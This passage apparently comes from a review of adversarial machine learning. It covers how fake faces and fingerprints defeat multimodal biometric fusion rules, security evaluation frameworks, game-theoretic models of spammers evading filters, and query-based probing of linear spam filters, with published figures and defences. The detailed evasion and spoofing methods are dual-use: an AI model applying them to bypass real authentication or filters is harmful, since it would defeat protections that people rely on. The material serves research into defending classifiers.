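| Face alone | 1% | 1% | 2% |
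| Fingerprint alone | 1% | 80% | 2% |
| AND | 0.01% | 0.8% | 3.96% |
| OR | 1.99% | 80.2% | 0.04% |

The AND rule comes closest to what the handbook's argument assumes, because the impostor still has to get past the face matcher. But the fake fingerprint makes the impostor 80 times as likely to succeed and leaves the system only slightly stricter than the face matcher alone. If the impostor also has a fake face that works 80% of the time, 64% of attempts succeed.

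The AND rule also rejects nearly twice as many genuine users as either matcher alone. To bring that rate back to 2%, the designer would have to loosen both matchers until each rejects about 1% of genuine users. If that raised each matcher's false acceptance rate to 2%, at least 1.6% of impostors with a fake fingerprint would get in, compared with 1% for the original face matcher alone.

When a system adds the face and fingerprint scores, one very high score can outweigh a poor one, as it can under McPAD's average rule. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the sum must reach 1.1. A genuine user who scores 0.7 for the face and 0.6 for the fingerprint gets 1.3, and an ordinary impostor who scores 0.2 and 0.1 gets 0.3. An impostor with the same face score and a fake fingerprint that scores 0.95 gets 1.15 and is accepted. Requiring at least 0.5 from each matcher would have stopped this attempt.

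Weighting the scores can make the system easier to fool. Suppose the fingerprint matcher is more accurate, so the designer gives it a weight of 0.7 and the face matcher 0.3, with a threshold of 0.55. The genuine user now scores 0.63, and the impostor with the fake fingerprint scores 0.725. If the impostor faked the face instead, again with a score of 0.95, the total would be only 0.355, below the threshold. The weights that work best against ordinary impostors therefore also make the fingerprint the more useful trait to fake.

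### Tests with simulated fakes

Making fake fingers is slow, so the first tests simulated them. The researchers replaced one of an impostor's two scores with a score from a genuine user. This is equivalent to a fake that the matcher cannot tell from the real trait.

Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009), in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, proposed two fusion rules designed with spoofing in mind and found them more robust than traditional ones. In a closely related study with the same approach, *Uma Nova Abordagem Robusta de Fusão Biométrica*, Ling, Rodrigues and Lee (2009) combined a face matcher with a fingerprint matcher and set each rule's threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary impostors got in. When they gave the impostors a genuine face sample together with the impostors' own fingerprints, the likelihood ratio rule let in 42.99%.

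The likelihood ratio and the weighted sum had been the two best rules on good samples, and the likelihood ratio had been the best when the test included poor ones. The spoof hurt the likelihood ratio most, but the weighted sum also got much worse. A rule that makes the most of ordinary differences between people will treat a near-perfect face match as very strong evidence, even when the match is faked, as it was in this test.

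In *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010) let the forger fake either the face or the fingerprint, and false acceptances rose dramatically in both cases. They also argue, as the handbook does not, that every extra sensor adds another point to attack. If an impostor can break a system by faking only some of its traits, adding a trait that is easy to fake may weaken it.

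Johnson, Tan and Schuckers (2010) ran a similar test with three traits (face, fingerprint and iris), and again an impostor could get in without faking all of them, according to Akhtar's *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks* (2012). They proposed reporting a separate spoof false acceptance rate, the share of spoofing attempts that succeed. A designer could then set the threshold where this rate, rather than the ordinary false acceptance rate, equals the false rejection rate. The system would then accept fewer spoofs but reject more genuine users.

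### Security evaluation as a what-if analysis

These studies each devised a test for one kind of system. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, turned the procedure into a general framework that a designer can apply before a classifier goes into use. The designer starts by describing the attacker:

- the goal, for example to pass as one particular user;
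- the knowledge, such as the features, the type of classifier or its exact parameters;
- the capability, meaning which data the attacker can change, and how far;
- the strategy that follows from these for a rational attacker.

The next step turns the description into a distribution of data. For items of class y, of which the attacker manipulates a share q, the framework uses

p(x | y) = q × p(x | y, manipulated) + (1 − q) × p(x | y, untouched).

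Untouched items keep the distribution of the data collected at design time. The designer can represent the distribution of manipulated items with a formula or a set of simulated attacks, then draw training and test sets from these distributions and measure performance in the usual way. Because the two sets can have different distributions, the same procedure covers both evasion and poisoning.

In the biometric example, the system uses the likelihood ratio to combine a face score and a fingerprint score. The impostor wants to pass as a chosen client. The impostor knows who the client is and which traits the system uses, but not how it combines them. The impostor can also fake one trait perfectly. Every impostor fakes a trait (q = 1), and no genuine user does (q = 0). The scores come from a public collection of 517 people by NIST, the US standards institute. Each person has one genuine comparison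 and 516 impostor comparisons.

At a threshold that accepts 90% of genuine users, the false acceptance rate is 0.1% in the standard test, 10% when impostors present a perfect fake face, and about 70% when they present a perfect fake fingerprint.

Biggio and colleagues conclude that the combined system is no more secure than each of its matchers alone, which is slightly stronger than the numbers support. A perfect fake gets the same scores as the genuine trait, so a fingerprint matcher that accepts 90% of genuine users would also accept 90% of perfect fake fingerprints. The figure for the combined system is 70%, so the face score still gives some protection against this attack.

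The combined system compares less favourably with one that uses only the face. A face-only system that accepted 90% of genuine users would also accept 90% of perfect fake faces, but a fake fingerprint would not work against it. If the client's fingerprint is much easier to copy than the client's face, adding the fingerprint sensor gives attackers an easier method that works about 70% of the time. Whether two traits are more secure than one depends on which trait the system would otherwise have used and on the effort each fake takes, which the false acceptance rates do not include.

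### Tests with real fakes

Assuming that a fake is perfect is pessimistic, and Akhtar, working in the same group at the University of Cagliari, tested that assumption with real fakes. The fake fingerprints were cast in silicone, latex, gelatin and alginate from moulds made with the owners' cooperation. Some of the fake faces were photographs taken under conditions similar to those for the system's own images and shown to the camera on a laptop screen. Others came from users' personal photographs, of the kind an attacker might find online, and a third set were printed photographs.

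No public collection contained spoofs of both traits from the same people, so Akhtar randomly paired the faces of some people with the fingerprints of others and averaged the results over 25 runs. Such pairing is common in the field and makes the two traits unrelated by construction. The table gives the results for two combinations of fakes, with every threshold set to accept 1% of ordinary impostors.

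| Fakes used | Rule | Genuine users rejected | Accepted with fake face only | Accepted with fake fingerprint only | Accepted with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latex finger, photo on screen | Sum | 17.4% | 15.6% | 28.4% | 46.0% |
| | Weighted sum | 5.1% | 2.2% | 64.9% | 67.8% |
| | Likelihood ratio | 5.5% | 1.2% | 64.9% | 66.4% |
| Silicone finger, personal photo | Sum | 28.8% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
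| | Weighted sum | 2.6% | 1.0% | 19.4% | 18.5% |
| | Likelihood ratio | 2.3% | 1.0% | 21.3% | 20.4% |

An imperfect fake of one trait could therefore get an impostor past these systems, often with a high chance of success. Under the weighted sum and the likelihood ratio, a latex fingerprint alone got almost two thirds of impostors in, and adding a photograph of the genuine user's face hardly helped. The fingerprint matcher was much more accurate than the face matcher, so both rules relied mainly on the fingerprint, as in the example with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

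The plain sum looks safer against fake fingerprints, particularly the silicone ones, but this came with more false rejections. It gave the weak face matcher as much influence as the strong fingerprint matcher and, at the same rate of ordinary false acceptances, rejected between 17% and 29% of genuine users. In the tests with latex fingers and screen photographs, it was also the easiest rule to fool with a fake face.

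The assumption of a perfect fake is more realistic for some traits than for others. Under the likelihood ratio, the system accepted 95.2% of impostors with simulated perfect fingerprints, but 64.9% with latex ones. In the comparison with silicone fingerprints, it accepted 96.8% with the simulated fakes and 21.3% with the silicone ones. Artificial fingers lose detail and introduce flaws that lower the score, even when the owner has helped to make the mould. A photograph on a screen came much closer to a perfect fake if it resembled the stored image, with 1.2% of impostors accepted, against 1.4% in the simulation. In *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) also conclude that faking a single trait can be enough, but that assuming perfect fakes can be too pessimistic.

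In the simulation with perfect fingerprints, impostors were accepted 95.2% of the time, about as often as genuine users (94.5%). The face score therefore added almost no protection against this attack. In the 2014 example, the face score cut the corresponding rate from 90% to about 70%. Both systems combined face and fingerprint scores using the likelihood ratio, but their matchers differed.

The weak claim has better support. Akhtar also compared one-trait and two-trait systems against impostors who faked every trait the system measured, using silicone fingers and on-screen photographs. The combined systems let in fewer of these impostors than either single-trait system, but still let in many. At the strictest threshold, chosen so that no ordinary impostor in the training data got in, the likelihood ratio rule accepted 0.31% of ordinary impostors in the test data and 55.01% of those who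 faked both traits.

*Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) reports similarly mixed results from simulations that ranged from no spoofing to completely successful spoofing. Combined systems were generally more robust than single matchers, but not always.

### Fusion rules that expect spoofing

One defence is to include spoofing in the fusion rule. Ling and colleagues propose an extended likelihood ratio that changes the model of impostors' scores. They assume that a fraction α of impostors try to spoof and that these are equally likely to fake the face, the fingerprint or both. Each matcher has a security level c between 0 and 1, and a fake of its trait succeeds with probability 1 − c. They model a successful fake as scoring like a genuine trait and a failed one as scoring like an ordinary impostor's trait.

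Ling and colleagues set α to 1%, with a security level of 0.3 for the face and 0.7 for the fingerprint, so a fake face succeeds 70% of the time and a fake fingerprint 30%. Write F for the ordinary likelihood ratio of the face score and P for that of the fingerprint score. The plain rule uses F × P. Working through all the cases, and leaving out the scores for sample quality that the full rule also takes into account, the extended rule uses

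F × P / (0.994 + 0.004 F + 0.0013 P + 0.0007 F × P).

The denominator limits how much one trait can raise the score. If an impostor's fake face matches extremely well (F = 1,000,000) but the fingerprint is evidence against the claimed identity (P = 0.01), the plain rule gives 10,000, the same as for a genuine user with F = P = 100. The extended rule gives the impostor about 2.5 and the genuine user about 1,170, so a threshold can separate them.

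In the test where the plain likelihood ratio accepted 42.99% of impostors, the extended rule accepted 4.33%. A fuzzy logic rule, which the designer builds from rules of thumb about the scores in near-ordinary language, accepted 4.71%. Ling and colleagues also found a trade-off between accuracy on ordinary data and robustness to spoofing.

Without quality scores, the extended rule did not improve results in the same way on Akhtar's data. With latex fingerprints and thresholds at 1%, it let in 64.7% of impostors, compared with 64.9% for the plain rule. Akhtar judges the extended rule significantly worse than the standard ones, although at this setting it performed almost the same as the plain rule. With silicone fingerprints and a stricter threshold of 0.1%, the extended rule rejected 8.3% of genuine users, compared with 4.6% for the plain rule, and let in almost as many fakes, though its rejection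 rate varied widely between runs.

Akhtar suspects that the assumption of perfect fakes made the extended rule too pessimistic. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rule did hardly better against simulated perfect fingerprints, where the assumption holds. At the 1% setting it accepted 94.9% of them, against 95.2% for the plain rule. Another possible reason is that the extended rule's result differs much from the plain rule's only when a ratio is very large. With P = 100 and F = 0.5, the plain rule gives 50 and the extended rule 43. A difference that small will seldom change a decision, so a convincing fake whose ratio isn't extreme could pass under both rules.

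The security levels are another weak point. Ling and colleagues chose theirs by hand, from general experience. In a later presentation, *Assessment of Biometric Robustness Against Spoof Attacks*, Rodrigues and Govindaraju acknowledge that such ratings have been subjective (low, medium or high) unless somebody measured error rates with actual fakes. They propose a measure that accounts for the time needed to make a fake and the discriminative information the fake loses. Unlike the false acceptance rate, this measure would include the attacker's effort.

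The Cagliari group replaced the perfect fake with fakes of varying quality. Akhtar's method has a parameter called attack strength, which sets where the scores of fakes fall between those of ordinary impostors and those of genuine users. The designer can repeat the evaluation at several strengths without making any fakes. *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (2016) develops the idea with a model in which strength varies from one attack to the next. To simulate attacks on one pair of matchers, it uses an average strength of 0.40 for fake fingerprints and 0.91 for fake faces, in line with Akhtar's finding that photographs come close to real faces, while artificial fingers do not come close to real fingers. The study also derives two fusion rules from the model and tests them on newer collections of fakes that were not used to build the model.

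With three or more traits, a designer can also limit the influence of a single fake by using the median score instead of the sum. However high the fake scores, the median cannot exceed the highest of the other scores. This doesn't help with two traits, because the median of two numbers is their average.

### Detecting the fake itself

The other defence is to add a detector that looks for signs of a fake, such as printing flaws or missing eye movements, before or alongside the matching. The detector is another classifier, and a system that requires both a match and a sign of life is again using an AND rule. In the worked example, a detector that stops 90% of fake fingerprints would cut the fake's success rate against the fingerprint matcher from 80% to 8%, provided the detector's errors are unrelated to the matcher's. Requiring a face match as well would cut it to 0.08%. If the detector wrongly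 stops 2% of genuine users, total false rejections rise to about 5.9%.

The detector checks for signs that the sample is artificial, which may be present even when the sample closely resembles the client. A second matcher would only measure that resemblance again. But attackers can adapt to the detector as well. Akhtar notes that a video replay contains blinking and head movement, which may defeat detectors that check for these. The 2016 study includes photographs with holes cut for the eyes, through which the attacker blinks.

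A high detection rate also doesn't show how secure the whole system is. In *Biometrics Evaluation under Spoofing Attacks*, Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel (2014) point out that many publications have treated spoof detection in isolation, although security ultimately depends on whether the verification system accepts the impostor. If the fakes that match well also look most alive, multiplying 80% by 10% understates the risk.

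An impostor can also bypass the sensor with an indirect attack, feeding data such as a synthetic face into the system behind the camera or fingerprint reader. Such a face need not show the edge of a photograph or the flicker of a screen, so a detector trained on those signs may miss it. Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues tested indirect attacks on a system that combined face and iris, and found it highly vulnerable under every fusion rule they considered. The AND rule would still require both traits to match, but an attacker who can inject data into one channel may be able to inject it into the other, in which case separate sensors no longer make the two checks independent.

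## Spam filtering as a game between filter and spammer

In the what-if analysis of biometric systems, the designer has to describe the attack. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, instead calculated the attack from what a spammer gains by getting a message through and loses by making each change to it. Biggio and colleagues describe this as the first framework for such problems in machine learning.

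Dalvi and colleagues had seen spam filters work well at first and then get worse. Spammers learned to add innocent words to their messages and to break up suspicious words with punctuation, and when filters adapted to these tricks, spammers found new ones. Learning methods for data that change over time already existed, but they did not allow the change to depend on the classifier.

### What each side gains and pays

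An e-mail x is a list of features x1, …, xn, such as which words it contains. Its true class y is + for spam and − for legitimate mail. The filter is a function C that assigns a class to every e-mail. The spammer's strategy is a function A that turns each spam message x into the version A(x) that the spammer sends. Nobody alters legitimate mail, so A(x) = x when y = −.

Four quantities describe the players' interests:

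- UC(c, y) is the filter's utility when it assigns class c to a message of class y. It is positive for correct decisions and negative for errors.
- Vi is the filter's cost of measuring feature i. For words in an e-mail it is close to zero, but in counter-terrorism a measurement can require many staff and expensive equipment, so a classifier might do better without it.
- UA(c, y) is the spammer's utility. It is positive when spam gets through, zero or negative when the filter catches it, and zero for legitimate mail.
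- Wi(xi, x′i) is the spammer's cost of changing feature i from xi to x′i. The cost of turning x into x′, written W(x, x′), is the sum over all changed features.

Each player wants to maximise an expected utility:

filter: E[ UC(C(A(x)), y) − Σ Vi ], summed over the features it measures;

spammer: E[ UA(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x)) ].

The penalty for changing an e-mail can include the damage to its message, because an e-mail that passes every filter is useless to a spammer if it no longer helps to sell the product.

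### The cheapest change that works

The game starts with a filter that takes no account of the spammer. The spammer knows this filter completely and looks for the best reply to it. If a spam message already passes, there is no reason to change it. If the filter flags it, let x* be the cheapest altered version that passes, and let G = UA(−, +) − UA(+, +) be the gain from getting through. The best response is then

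A(x) = x* if the filter flags x and W(x, x*) < G; otherwise A(x) = x.

If every change costs 1, W(x, x*) is the smallest number of changes that gets the message through. This is m(x), the quantity that hardness of evasion and adversarial risk are both based on. The game also explains why the attacker's changes are limited, since a spammer stops where the cost exceeds the gain.

Dalvi and colleagues worked this out for naive Bayes, then the standard type of classifier for spam. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class, so each one adds its own amount to the score:

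s(x) = ln[P(+) / P(−)] + Σ ln[P(xi | +) / P(xi | −)] − T.

Words more common in spam raise the score, and words more common in legitimate mail lower it. The filter flags x if s(x) is above 0. T depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a correct decision is worth 1, a missed spam message −1 and a blocked legitimate message −10, then T = ln(11/2). The filter therefore flags a message only if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate.

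Suppose a spam message scores 2.0, and the spammer can add words that each lower the score by 0.8 at a cost of 1. Two words lower the score to 0.4, which the filter still blocks, but three lower it to −0.4, which gets through. Evading the filter therefore costs at least 3. A spammer who gains 5 from getting through adds the words and nets 2, but one who gains only 2 sends the message unchanged, and the filter catches it.

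The search is harder when words differ in both effect and cost. Suppose one word lowers the score by 1.8 at a cost of 2, and two others lower it by 1.1 each at a cost of 1.5 each. The first word lowers the score most per unit of cost, but it is not enough by itself, and adding either of the others raises the total cost to 3.5. The other two together lower the score by 2.2, which is enough, at a cost of only 3. In general, finding the cheapest combination is NP-hard, as in the knapsack problem. Dalvi and colleagues made the search manageable by rounding the scores to a grid and building up the best solution one feature at a time, which can come as close to the optimum as desired.

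They also found a shortcut for messages that are not worth disguising. If no change lowers the score by at least s(x)/G per unit of cost, the spammer should leave the message alone. In the example, each word lowers the score by 0.8 per unit of cost. A spammer who gains 5 needs at least 2.0/5 = 0.4, so a search is worthwhile, but one who gains 2 needs at least 2.0/2 = 1.0 and can give up without searching.

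### Working back to the original message

The filter moves next, and it assumes that the spammer has just played this best response. When it receives a message x′, it asks which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

PA(x′ | +) = Σ P(x | +), over all x with A(x) = x′.

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unaltered. The filter uses this sum in place of P(x′ | +) and then decides as before, by comparing the expected utilities of the two classes.

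Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad. Three in a million legitimate e-mails look exactly like x′, and so do two in a million unaltered spam messages. The ordinary filter gives x′ a score of ln(2/3), about −0.4, and lets it through. Now suppose the spammer would turn another ten in a million spam messages into x′. The probability of x′ among spam is then 12 in a million, four times its probability among legitimate mail, so a filter that accounts for the spammer's changes flags it.

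Checking every possible original would take far too long, but the filter can rule most of them out because the spammer makes no unnecessary changes. Suppose an added word lowered the score by 0.8. If x′ scores −0.4, removing the word gives 0.4, which the filter would block, so the spammer needed it. If x′ scores −1.0, removing the word gives −0.2, which still passes, so the spammer would not have added it. In their experiments, Dalvi and colleagues simplified further by using a lower bound on the sum that counts only originals that differ from x′ in a single feature, and they report that this worked well.

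By the same reasoning, the adversary-aware filter can pass a message that looks like plain spam as legitimate. If disguising the message would have brought the spammer a net gain, the model implies that the spammer would have disguised it. The message can't be an altered one either, because a spammer has no reason to turn spam into something that the ordinary filter flags. Its probability among spam is therefore zero.

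### Results on two collections of e-mail

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, which contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, and on Email-Data, with 642 legitimate messages about conferences and jobs and 789 spam messages. They simulated three kinds of spammer, each of whom gained 20 for every spam message that got through:

- The first could add words at a cost of 1 each, which allows up to 20 words.
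- The second could add words at a cost of 0.1 per character, which allows up to 200 characters.
- The third could replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words, at a cost of 1 each.

The filter scored 1 for each correct decision and −1 for each spam message it missed. The penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 10, 100 or 1,000. The table gives the errors on Ling-Spam for the lowest and highest of these penalties.

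| Spam | Filter | Spam missed, penalty 10 | Legitimate flagged, penalty 10 | Spam missed, penalty 1,000 | Legitimate flagged, penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Ordinary | 94 | 2 | 165 | 1 |
| Words added, cost per word | Ordinary | 481 | 2 | 481 | 1 |
| | Adversary-aware | 93 | 0 | 164 | 0 |
| Words added, cost per character | Ordinary | 477 | 2 | 477 | 1 |
| | Adversary-aware | 94 | 0 | 165 | 0 |
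| Synonyms | Ordinary | 408 | 2 | 414 | 1 |
| | Adversary-aware | 164 | 1 | 229 | 0 |

A spammer who could add up to 20 words got every message past the ordinary filter. Against the same attack, the adversary-aware filter missed about as much spam as the ordinary filter did without an attack. It did worse when the spammer used synonyms, missing about a third of the spam at the lowest penalty, but the ordinary filter missed 85%. On Email-Data, where more than half the messages are spam, the ordinary filter's errors under attack outweighed its correct decisions, so its average utility fell below zero.

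Dalvi and colleagues attribute the drop in false positives to the spammer's behaviour. Because the spammer seldom sends spam unaltered, the filter can let through legitimate messages that look like unaltered spam. At the highest penalty, when each added word lowers the spammer's utility by 1, the filter's average utility per message is 0.32 for the ordinary filter and 0.89 for the aware one. About three fifths of that difference comes from a single legitimate e-mail that the ordinary filter blocked.

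The near-complete recovery is less surprising given that the simulated spammer followed the same formula that the filter was working backwards from, with the same costs and gain. The experiment shows that the filter can undo an attack it has predicted correctly, in under 5 milliseconds per message on average. It provides little evidence of how the filter would perform against a spammer who behaves differently.

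### What the filter has to know

The model assumes that each player knows all the other's parameters, and that the spammer also knows the naive Bayes model the filter has learned. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, and Biggio and colleagues call this assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. Dalvi and colleagues agree that it is unlikely to hold in practice, but consider it plausible that each side can make a rough guess.

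The filter they derived may need more than a rough guess of the spammer's gain. Suppose it is set for a gain of 5 per message, when the true gain is 2. The spammer in the earlier example then sends the message with a score of 2.0 unaltered, because the three words needed to disguise it would cost more than the gain. The filter is designed on the assumption that any such spam would be disguised, so it lets the message through as legitimate. The ordinary filter would have caught it. A spammer who was too lazy to disguise the message would benefit in the same way.

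Dalvi and colleagues did not report how the aware filter performs on unaltered spam. A system that flags whatever either the aware filter or the ordinary filter flags would catch this message, but it would also bring back the ordinary filter's false positives.

Later work mostly kept the assumption. According to the review *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), no known extension of the 2004 model had dropped it. The review gives the example of a game in which both players know each other's payoffs. *Adversarial classification* (2018), which has the same main title as the original paper, instead models a filter with incomplete information about the spammer. This filter did better than naive Bayes on both altered and unaltered mail, with an overall accuracy above 0.9. False positives and false negatives both became more frequent, apparently gradually, as the filter had less information about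 the spammer.

Setting the cost of each added word at 1 simplifies the computation, but nobody measured what a word costs a real spammer, and software can add twenty words as easily as one. The total cost is also a plain sum, so the model cannot represent a trick that takes a lot of effort to invent but none to reuse on later messages.

The model also assumes clean training data, which excludes poisoning. This assumption is reasonable for a filter that its operator trains offline on a controlled collection of e-mails. Biggio and colleagues point out that it fails for some intrusion detectors that keep learning from live traffic.

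### One round or many

In the game described so far, the spammer attacks on the assumption that the filter doesn't know about the attack, the filter responds, and the game ends. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) calls this procedure myopic. A spammer who expected the filter to work backwards from the disguised message might choose a disguise that takes more effort but is harder to trace.

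Game theorists usually deal with such chains of anticipation by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Dalvi and colleagues state, without printing the proof, that an equilibrium always exists if every change either has a cost of 1 or is impossible. They also state that it can be found in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. But that number is enormous, and the calculation requires the exact probability of every message.

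In general the problem is worse, because a strategy for the filter must classify every possible message. If messages differ only in which of 20 words they contain, there are about a million possible messages, and the number of possible filters has more than 300,000 digits. Dalvi and colleagues also doubted that an equilibrium would be much use against real spammers, since it assumes that the opponent plays optimally.

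One simulation repeated the game over several rounds on the Ling-Spam dataset, with the spammer adding words to its messages. To simplify the attack, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions in each round and attacked that model, and the filter then responded. The adversary-aware filter did much better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but its utility kept alternating between two values instead of settling.

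The reason is that good words lose their effect when spammers use them heavily and regain it when spammers stop. Suppose "syntax" is a strong sign of legitimate mail. Spammers add it to their messages, it becomes common in spam, and the retrained filter no longer counts it in a message's favour. The spammers switch to other words, "syntax" becomes rare in spam again, and after the next retraining it is worth adding again.

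### When a prediction game has an equilibrium

In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, Brückner and Scheffer (2009) changed the game so that both players move at the same time and neither sees the other's choice. They gave conditions under which exactly one equilibrium exists, but the mathematician Christian Kanzow later found a flaw in the proof. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) withdrew the old theorem and proved a new one.

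In their game, the filter chooses a weight for each feature, collected in a vector w, and flags a message x if w·x is positive. The senders choose how to change the n training messages x1, …, xn into new versions ẋ1, …, ẋn. In the version based on logistic regression, with all messages equally important, each side minimises a cost:

filter: (1/n) Σ ln(1 + exp(−yi w·ẋi)) + (ρF/2) ‖w‖²;

senders: (1/n) Σ ln(1 + exp(w·ẋi)) + (ρS/2n) Σ ‖ẋi − xi‖².

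Here yi is 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The first term of the filter's objective penalises errors, and the second penalises large weights. The senders' objective penalises messages that look like spam and changes to their messages. The senders' gain need not equal the filter's loss, unlike in worst-case models where the attacker only wants to do damage.

At least one equilibrium exists if the loss functions are smooth and convex (curved upwards, so that a local minimum is also a global one), the penalties are strongly convex, and each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set. Showing that there is only one takes more. The two players' loss functions must have the same curvature, and the penalties must be strong enough. There is also a more technical condition on how the costs of different messages interact. For the logistic version above, all this comes down to

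ρF × ρS ≥ 1.

If senders can change their messages easily, ρS is small and the filter must keep its weights small to compensate. With ρS = 8, for instance, ρF must be at least 0.125. A unique equilibrium matters because the players cannot coordinate. If there are two equilibria and each player picks a different one, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When Brückner and colleagues violated it by a factor of up to four, their algorithms still found the same equilibrium from every starting point. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or began to approach different equilibria.

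These results do not solve the 2004 game. Words that are either present or absent do not form a convex set, so Brückner and colleagues let features take values between present and absent. They expect this to make the filter more cautious than necessary, though less cautious than a worst-case filter. Their model also still assumes that the players know each other's cost functions.

The equilibrium filter is somewhat less accurate than ordinary logistic regression when nobody attacks. On unaltered messages from an e-mail provider, its F-measure (the F1 score used in the intrusion detection tests) was 0.924, compared with 0.957 for logistic regression. When the senders played their equilibrium strategy, the equilibrium filter scored 0.925 and logistic regression 0.912. Given these scores, the equilibrium filter would have the higher average F-measure only if the senders played that strategy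 more than about 72% of the time. On a collection from public mailing lists, where the equilibrium filter scored 0.003 lower without an attack and 0.018 higher with one, the threshold would be about 14%.

Brückner and colleagues also trained filters on old e-mails and tested them on later ones from four collections, each divided into 20 periods. A support vector machine trained for the equilibrium did significantly better than an ordinary one in 65 of the 80 comparisons and significantly worse in two. This is better evidence than a simulated attack because the changes in the e-mails came from real senders, although mail also changes over the years for reasons unrelated to filters. The advantage was greatest with small training sets, and training took up to 150 times as long.

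### One classifier at a time

Neither game by itself supports a conclusion about ensembles. Dalvi and colleagues derived their algorithms for a single naive Bayes filter, and Brückner and colleagues analysed a single set of weights. In the general formulas of 2004, C could stand for an ensemble, because the spammer's best response depends only on the final decision. But the model does not include the number of members or the combining rule, so it does not imply that an ensemble makes the spammer's easiest successful change harder.

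To find out, one has to replace C with a particular ensemble, work out which change to each message takes the spammer the least effort, and compare that effort with what a single classifier requires. Biggio and colleagues applied the model for this purpose to filters with added tests and to a classifier chosen at random.

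## Attackers who probe a classifier, and features that disappear

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows everything about the filter. A real spammer rarely does, but can open an account with the same e-mail provider, send test messages to it and see which ones arrive. In 2005, Lowd and Meek asked how many such tests an attacker needs to find a disguise that is nearly as good for the attacker as the best one.

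### What an outsider can find out by testing

The attacker in their model starts with one item that the classifier flags and one that it passes, and can submit any other item to learn the verdict on it. Each such test is a membership query. The attacker would most like to use a particular item t, for instance the spam message that would sell the most, and pays for every departure from it:

cost(x) = Σ ci |xi − ti|.

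Here ci is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any item the classifier passes. If the features are yes/no and each change costs 1, it equals m(t), the smallest number of changes that gets the message through.

Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers ACRE learnable (for "adversarial classifier reverse engineering") if some method always finds a lowest-cost passing item with a polynomial number of queries. This means that the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting items. A family is ACRE k-learnable if some method, under the same limit on queries, always finds a passing item whose cost is at most k times the minimum. The attacker needs to find only one such item, not reconstruct the whole classifier.

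Some classifiers are not learnable in this sense. Suppose a filter looks at 20 yes/no features and passes only two of the million or so possible messages. An attacker who knows the one that suits them less can find the other only by guessing. But such a filter would also block nearly all legitimate mail.

The main results concern linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the sum with a threshold. If the features can take any value, the attacker can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost, for any ε above zero, with a polynomial number of queries. This case is easy because the attacker never needs to change more than one feature. Suppose the score has to fall by 6. Each unit of change in one feature lowers the score by 3 at a cost of 2, and each unit of change in another lowers it by 2 at a cost of 1. Changing only the first feature costs 4, changing only the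 second costs 3, and changing both costs between 3 and 4.

The attacker can change a yes/no feature only once, so the easiest disguise may combine several features, as in the knapsack problem that Dalvi and colleagues' spammer faced. Lowd and Meek prove that even finding out whether such a feature matters is NP-complete. Suppose three features have a weight of 4, a fourth has a weight of 1, and the filter flags any total above 6. The first three can add up only to 0, 4, 8 or 12, and adding 1 never pushes a total past 6, so the fourth feature is irrelevant. With a threshold of 4, it would change the result whenever exactly one of the others is present. With many features of different weights, checking all the combinations takes far too long.

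The attacker does not need this knowledge. If every change is equally difficult, a polynomial number of queries is enough to find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes, so linear classifiers with yes/no features are ACRE 2-learnable. The proof does not cover cases where some changes are harder than others, such as when a spammer can respell a word more easily than remove a link.

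### Probing two spam filters

Lowd and Meek tested the theory on two linear filters, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy (logistic regression). They trained both on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. The filters used almost 290,000 yes/no features, but the simulated attacker mostly worked with a list of ordinary English words. Lowd and Meek ran the search 1,000 times for each filter and word list, and compared the number of words changed with the true minimum. The table gives medians.

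| Word list | Filter | Words changed | Cost relative to the minimum | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 |
| | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 |

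Even the worst disguise was only 1.5 times the minimum, well below the guaranteed limit of twice the minimum. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a starting point, which made up 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek expect that an attacker could usually succeed in these cases by trying a different pair of messages.

The naive Bayes filter took two to three times as many word changes to evade as the maximum entropy filter. Lowd and Meek attribute this to the maximum entropy filter having more large weights, so that a few changes moved its score a long way. Both filters are single linear classifiers trained on the same messages, so combining classifiers does not explain the difference.

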